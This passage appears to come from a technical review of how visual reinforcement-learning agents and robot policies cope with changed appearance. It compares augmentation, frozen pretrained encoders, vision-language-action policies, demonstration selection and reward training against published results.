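Batra and Sukhatme also object that an augmentation may simply put images like those of the test into the training data. For example, random convolution recolours the training scenes, and researchers then test the agent on recoloured scenes. The agent may have learned to ignore colour in general, or only within the range it trained on.

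Hansen and colleagues present this overlap as the aim, and suggest choosing a set of alterations so large that it probably includes the unseen changes. That is sensible when the designer knows roughly what the agent will meet, such as the lamps in a particular warehouse. But a good test score may not predict how well the agent handles a different kind of change.

Their own results allow a rough check, because they ran SODA and SVEA with two alterations each and tested them on two kinds of change. Averaging their scores over the five tasks gives:

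| Method and alteration | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, small shifts only | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 |

With SODA, random convolution added 247 points on new colours but only 5 on video backgrounds, so the agent had learned to handle the kind of change it trained on and almost nothing else. Overlays, which blend a photograph into each image, helped on videos and came within a few points of random convolution on colours. Blending also changes the colour of nearly every pixel, so overlays may do better only because they train the agent on both kinds of change.

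Park and colleagues argue that VIGOR's consistency losses matter more than the choice of image alteration. They replaced the overlays with either random convolution or a method that removes some coarse or fine patterns from the image. Both versions still did well in unfamiliar scenes on three control tasks. Images with patterns removed don't look much like images with video backgrounds, so this is some evidence that the agent learned to handle more than the changes it saw in training. But overlays still worked best, and the comparison left out the robot-arm tasks, where an agent trained with only small shifts scored less than half as much as VIGOR.

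A better test would train a separate group of agents on each kind of alteration, then test every group on all the kinds at increasing strengths. If an augmentation helps only because it includes the changes used in the test, scores should be high where the training and test changes match and low elsewhere. KAGE-Bench has separate controls for backgrounds, filters, lights and ground colour, and its simulator is fast enough to make this experiment practical.

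## Pretrained vision and large robot policies

An agent that learns to see in a single maze or robot scene sees only a narrow range of colours, textures and lighting. Augmentation widens that range, but only in ways the designer thinks of. Another option is to start with an encoder already trained on a huge collection of photographs. Researchers often freeze this encoder, keeping its weights fixed while they train only the part of the agent that chooses actions.

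Freezing the encoder means that training on the task cannot teach it to pick out the background of the training scene. The policy can still overfit, because an encoder that can tell a beach from a forest has to represent backgrounds, and the policy can learn to depend on that information.

### Frozen encoders trained on photographs

PIE-G, which did well in several of the tests described earlier, learns from reward on top of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that had learned to label ImageNet photographs. Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, froze this network, took the features from the second of its four blocks, and trained one more layer along with the policy and value function. They also used strongly altered training images, as SVEA does, so comparing PIE-G with SVEA gives a rough idea of what the photographs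 add. Averaging the published returns over the simulated control tasks gives:

| Test scenes | DrQ, small shifts only | SVEA | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours (5 tasks) | 468 | 755 | 785 |
| Easy videos (6 tasks) | 499 | 748 | 744 |
| Hard videos (6 tasks) | 121 | 408 | 593 |

PIE-G scored about the same as SVEA on new colours and easy videos, and 45% higher on hard videos. Yuan and colleagues report a 55% gain on the hard videos because they average the percentage gains of the six tasks. The two methods also use different networks, so the photographs may not account for the whole difference.

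A cleaner comparison kept the method the same and changed only whether training could update the encoder. Updating the encoder lowered the return with hard videos from 600 to 455 for walking and from 852 to 771 for standing. The encoder had been pretrained on the same photographs in both cases, so the later updates must have made it less robust.

The choice of features mattered even more. In the walking task with new colours, the agent scored 884 with features from the second block and 306 with features from the last. The last block mainly represents what kind of thing a picture shows, which doesn't help much in estimating the angle of a leg.

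PIE-G also adjusts to the test scene. Its encoder uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its average and spread. Networks normally use the values from training, but PIE-G recalculates them from the test images. If new lighting doubles a feature everywhere, the rescaling cancels the change. Yuan and colleagues found that this improved scores in the hardest scenes. The test still counts as zero-shot because the agent gets no reward or further training during it, but some of the agent's robustness comes from this adjustment rather than from pretraining on photographs.

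### Which encoders hold up when the scene changes

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 frozen encoders. They trained policies to imitate expert demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. Each encoder was used in 60 policies, with two camera angles and three seeds per task. They then tested the policies with new lighting, new textures and extra objects.

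Some of the encoders were designed for robots, and several of these were trained on videos of people handling objects. They worked well in the training scenes, but the best of them ranked only seventh overall. The success rate of one fell from 39.9% to 6.6% when the scene changed. Encoders trained on ImageNet photographs often did better, even though ImageNet has 1.2 million images and the largest video collection had 4.5 million frames.

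The best predictor of robustness among the vision transformers was how well they picked out objects. A vision transformer assigns attention weights to the patches of an image, which determine how much each patch contributes to its summary of the whole. In some encoders these weights trace the outlines of objects, although nobody trained them to do so. Burns and colleagues call this emergent segmentation and measure it with the Jaccard index,

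$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $A$ is the region the encoder attends to and $B$ the region the object really covers. If $A$ has 60 pixels, $B$ has 50 and they share 40, the index is $40/70$, or 0.57.

Vision transformers with a higher index generally succeeded more often in changed scenes and did best as the number of extra objects grew. Shape bias predicted almost nothing about the transformers' robustness, but it was correlated with robustness among the ResNets. These comparisons rest on few encoders, since the index applies only to the transformers and Burns and colleagues had to exclude five of the 15 encoders from the shape-bias analysis. The correlation between the index and success also doesn't show that tracing outlines causes robustness. The encoders that did well were often pretrained on more heavily altered images, which could have produced both the outline tracing and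 the robustness.

Burns and colleagues tested one pair of encoders on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. The encoder with good segmentation succeeded in four of ten trials, while the one designed for control succeeded in none. The test changed the screwdriver's position as well as the lighting, so it measured more than robustness to appearance.

Agents trained by reward show equally large differences between encoders. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find a named object, such as a bed, in simulated houses. The test houses had the same floor plan, object positions and starting points, but new wall and floor materials, lighting, sky, objects and clutter. Each row of the table averages 25 runs, five seeds in each of five houses.

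| Agent | Success in training house | Success with everything changed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, encoder learned from scratch | 93% | 29% |
| PPO, scratch, with colour augmentation | 93% | 34% |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 92% | 26% |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 90% | 39% |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 66% |
| DreamerV3, scratch | 76% | 62% |
| TD-MPC2, scratch | 99% | 54% |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 80% |

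MAE, I-JEPA and DINOv2 are vision transformers pretrained on unlabelled images. PPO did no better with MAE than with an encoder it learned itself, while DINOv2 more than doubled PPO's success. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't protect an agent from overfitting to appearance. The three pretrained encoders differ in training images and objectives, so the experiment can't show why DINOv2 is better.

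Srivastava and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. Replacing the goal object with a different-looking one altered very few pixels, but it cut the success rate of PPO with its own encoder from 94% to 58%. The agents with frozen encoders still succeeded at least 82% of the time. The new object also had a slightly different shape, so the change wasn't purely one of appearance. Pretraining an encoder on images of many beds apparently makes an unfamiliar bed easier to recognise.

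New walls, floors and ceilings remained a problem for every agent. On their own they lowered average success from 94% to 66%, whereas clutter had no effect and new lighting lowered success by two percentage points. TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 had the highest success rate with the new surfaces, at 89%, compared with 72% for PPO with the same encoder. The effect varied greatly between houses, with success falling from 96% to 87% in one and from 90% to 32% in another. Each house had only one new set of materials, so the averages may depend heavily on which materials the researchers used.

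Earlier work had found no benefit from pretrained encoders in agents with world models. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the tests had been too mild, because the agents had trained on 80% of the object colours and positions and were tested on the remaining 20%. They gave DreamerV3 pretrained encoders, trained it to drive in bright weather, and tested it in fog, rain and darkness. They also trained a robot arm at one table and tested it at a darker one, with new objects in new places.

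Under these severe changes, agents with pretrained encoders did much better than agents whose encoders were trained from scratch. Pretraining helps less when the training environments already vary in the same ways as the test environments, because an agent can learn to handle that variation during training.

Jones and colleagues also found that updating only the last quarter of the encoder's layers gave the best average performance under the most extreme changes. Updating the encoder was harmful in PIE-G, but Jones and colleagues updated only those last layers, at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the agent, so their encoder probably kept most of what it had learned from photographs.

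A frozen encoder also reduces computation during training. *SegDAC* (2025) builds its agent on SAM, a large network that divides images into segments, and uses reward to train only the rest of the agent. Since the encoder never changes, the agent can store the encoded segments instead of the images and doesn't need to run SAM again during each update. However, the features may not suit the task, and training on reward can't correct them.

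### Real robots and a new tablecloth

Vision-language-action policies take pretraining further. They start from a network trained on images and text, learn to control robots from large collections of demonstrations, and usually train again on a few demonstrations of the target task. These final demonstrations are often recorded at one table under the same lighting. Policies built on video-prediction models go through a similar final stage.

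Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Mask World Model*, tried to keep appearance out of what such a policy predicts. A model that predicts future video has to predict the tablecloth and the reflections as well as the robot. Their model instead predicts masks, which are flat-coloured maps of where the robot arm and the relevant objects will be. A separate program drew the masks for the training videos, but the policy needs only ordinary camera images when it is used. In a second stage of training, the policy learns to copy demonstrated actions and is no longer trained to predict masks.

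They compared it with π0, a vision-language-action policy, and GE-ACT, which builds on a model that predicts ordinary video. All three learned from the same 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks: putting food in a basket, putting a pen in a drawer, pouring water and shelving a book. Without further training, each policy then attempted each task 20 times under each condition on a real robot arm.

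| Policy | Usual scene | New tablecloth | New lighting | New object colours | Average of the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask World Model | 67.5% | 27.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| π0 | 38.8% | 13.8% | 17.5% | 26.3% | 19.2% |
| GE-ACT | 23.8% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The Mask World Model succeeded more than twice as often as π0 in the changed scenes, but it was also much better in the usual scene. It retained 62% of its usual success rate, compared with 49% for π0 and 53% for GE-ACT. Its success rate still fell the most, by 25 percentage points compared with 20 for π0 and 11 for GE-ACT, because it started from a higher rate.

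Its advantage over π0 in the share retained came mostly from the lighting test, where it kept 83% and π0 kept 45%. With new object colours, π0 kept slightly more (68% against 63%), but 80 trials per figure are too few to tell whether that difference is real. Lou and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so the results also don't show how much a policy would vary between training runs.

Every policy's success rate fell most when the tablecloth changed. π0 shelved the book in 70% of trials on the usual cloth and 10% on a new one, but in 65% when the objects changed colour instead. The Mask World Model's success rate also fell by more than half, even though its masks leave out the tablecloth. This may be because its second stage trains on actions alone, with demonstrations only from the usual scene, so the policy can learn to rely on the cloth again. Or the model may find objects less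 reliably against an unfamiliar pattern. Comparing the predicted masks on old and new cloths could distinguish between these explanations.

### A white background and the wrong pull

The tablecloth results show that policies depend on the background, but not that they have learned a rule linking it to an action. A bookshelf experiment in *CUPID* (2025) gives better evidence of such a rule. A robot had to take a particular book from a shelf, pulling it out vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both pulls, but each was more common with a different background colour. When the background was white, the pull was usually horizontal.

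The policy learned this one task from these demonstrations, without the broad pretraining of π0. The tests kept the background white and varied the number and position of the other books. The robot succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). It often pulled a book out horizontally when another lay on top of it, which made the top book fall.

CUPID looks for the demonstrations that cause such failures. If $\mathcal D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\xi$ one of them, the quantity of interest is

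$$J(\pi_{\mathcal D\setminus\xi})-J(\pi_{\mathcal D}),$$

the change in expected return if the policy had trained without $\xi$. Training a new policy for every demonstration would take far too long. CUPID instead runs the existing policy a few times, records which trials succeed, and uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in those trials. It then removes the demonstrations with the worst estimated effect.

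In the bookshelf task, the removed demonstrations were mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Without them, the two types of pull were spread more evenly across the backgrounds, and a new policy trained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded in 84% of trials. With 25 trials per policy, the gain of 40 points is uncertain by about 20 points either way, but it is too large to explain by chance variation between trials.

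Another selection method, which preferred the horizontal pulls because they varied less, barely improved the policy, so using fewer demonstrations doesn't by itself explain the gain. The experiment therefore supports the earlier account of shortcuts, in which exceptions are often too rare to remove a learned correlation. It also shows that a robot can learn such a shortcut from imitation alone.

Broad pretraining may not prevent this. The same paper reports that π0 also improved when its final training used demonstrations that CUPID had selected using smaller policies. The tasks were tying a knot and moving a bin, so this result concerns poor demonstrations in general, not backgrounds.

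Selecting demonstrations works only if the set contains the right exceptions, so if every demonstration has the same background, someone has to add variety. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, generated copies of real demonstrations with new backgrounds and lighting, and chose how many to mix in by measuring how coherent the images' features remained. They report that this raised the success of π0 and another imitation-trained policy in unfamiliar conditions by over 54%. They also found that the proportion matters, because adding more synthetic video doesn't steadily improve a policy's predictions.

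### Repairing a policy with one demonstration

Results from simulation can look far better than those from the tablecloth test. In 2025, Fei and colleagues introduced LIBERO-Plus, which adds changes such as new camera positions, lighting and textures to LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (December 2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues combined some of these changes with further camera positions from other work to make a benchmark called Libero-V. All the policies they tested had learned from demonstrations.

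They argue that a changed view mostly disturbs the visual encoder and leaves the rest of the policy sound. If so, a small correction to the encoder's output should restore performance. Their simplest correction rescales and shifts each feature,

$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta,$$

where $F$ holds the features of the image patches and $\odot$ multiplies them one by one. With 2,048 features, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have only 4,096 numbers between them. A larger version adds a correction to the weights inside the encoder, with 4.7 million numbers. Both learn from a single demonstration of each task in the new conditions, while the rest of the policy stays frozen.

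| Policy | New camera position | New lighting | New textures | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, zero-shot | 50.3% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, further trained on LIBERO-Plus | 65.2% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| π0.5, zero-shot | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| π0.5, features rescaled | 87.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| π0.5, encoder corrected | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
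| π0.5, correction across the policy | 90.3% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.5% |

The demonstration greatly improved success after changes in camera position, but such changes don't test whether a policy relies on colour or texture. With new lighting and textures, π0.5 already succeeded about 96% of the time without the demonstration, which added at most about one percentage point.

The zero-shot scores show that π0.5 performs well under the lighting and textures in this benchmark but poorly from new camera positions. The scores after adaptation show that the camera problem is easy to fix if someone can supply a demonstration from the new position. Without that demonstration, the policy remains unreliable when a user moves the camera.

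The smallest correction is the best evidence that the rest of the policy is sound. It is hard to see how 4,096 numbers, applied equally to every patch, could store new instructions for dozens of tasks, so most of the skill must already have been there. But this doesn't prove that the fault lay only in the encoder, because a correction spread across the whole policy worked about as well as one confined to the encoder, and a change in one part of a network can compensate for a weakness in another.

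Li and colleagues also offer a proof, which is less convincing. It bounds the change in the policy's actions by the distance between a new image's encoding and the average encoding of the training images. A correction could make this bound small by moving every new encoding close to that average, but the policy would then take nearly the same action in every situation. A useful guarantee would compare each new image with the old view of the same moment, as the bound by Lyu and colleagues does.

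π0 kept about a third of its success on a new tablecloth in the real world, while π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded more than 90% of the time with new textures in simulation. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their policies, tasks, textures and amounts of training data all differ. Still, a high score in LIBERO is weak evidence that a policy will cope with a new table in a real room.

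### What reward training adds

Imitation and reward training can lead to the same shortcut. In the earlier example with two weights, the loss $\tfrac12(s+a)^2$ is also half the squared error of a policy that copies an expert's action $-s$, so gradient descent leads to the same reliance on scenery in both cases.

Training with reward should help in other ways. An agent that learns by trial and error practises recovering from mistakes, which expert demonstrations often don't show. Its varied behaviour can also break correlations that depend on always acting the same way, like the clock in *Sonic*. In the bookshelf task, a robot trained by reward would lose points for pulling a book from under another, provided that training included white backgrounds with stacked books. But trial and error against a single background doesn't expose the agent to new ones. The PPO agents in the simulated houses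 learned entirely from reward, and without a pretrained encoder they still did badly when the houses looked different.

Two studies from 2025 compared the training methods directly and reached different results on appearance. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a vision-language model to play a card game from pictures of the cards and to navigate from street photographs. After an initial phase of supervised training on worked examples, they continued with either more examples or reward. The visual tests changed the colour of the suits in the card game and the city in the navigation task. Reward training improved performance in both, while more supervised training made it worse. The model answered in text and didn't control a robot, and a new city changes much more than colours and textures.

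In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action robot policy, to pick up and place objects in simulation, using either demonstrations or PPO. PPO gave better results with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and when objects started in new positions or moved during the task. It had no clear advantage over imitation with unfamiliar tables, textures and image noise. This fits the idea that trial and error gives a robot experience of more situations but not of more appearances.
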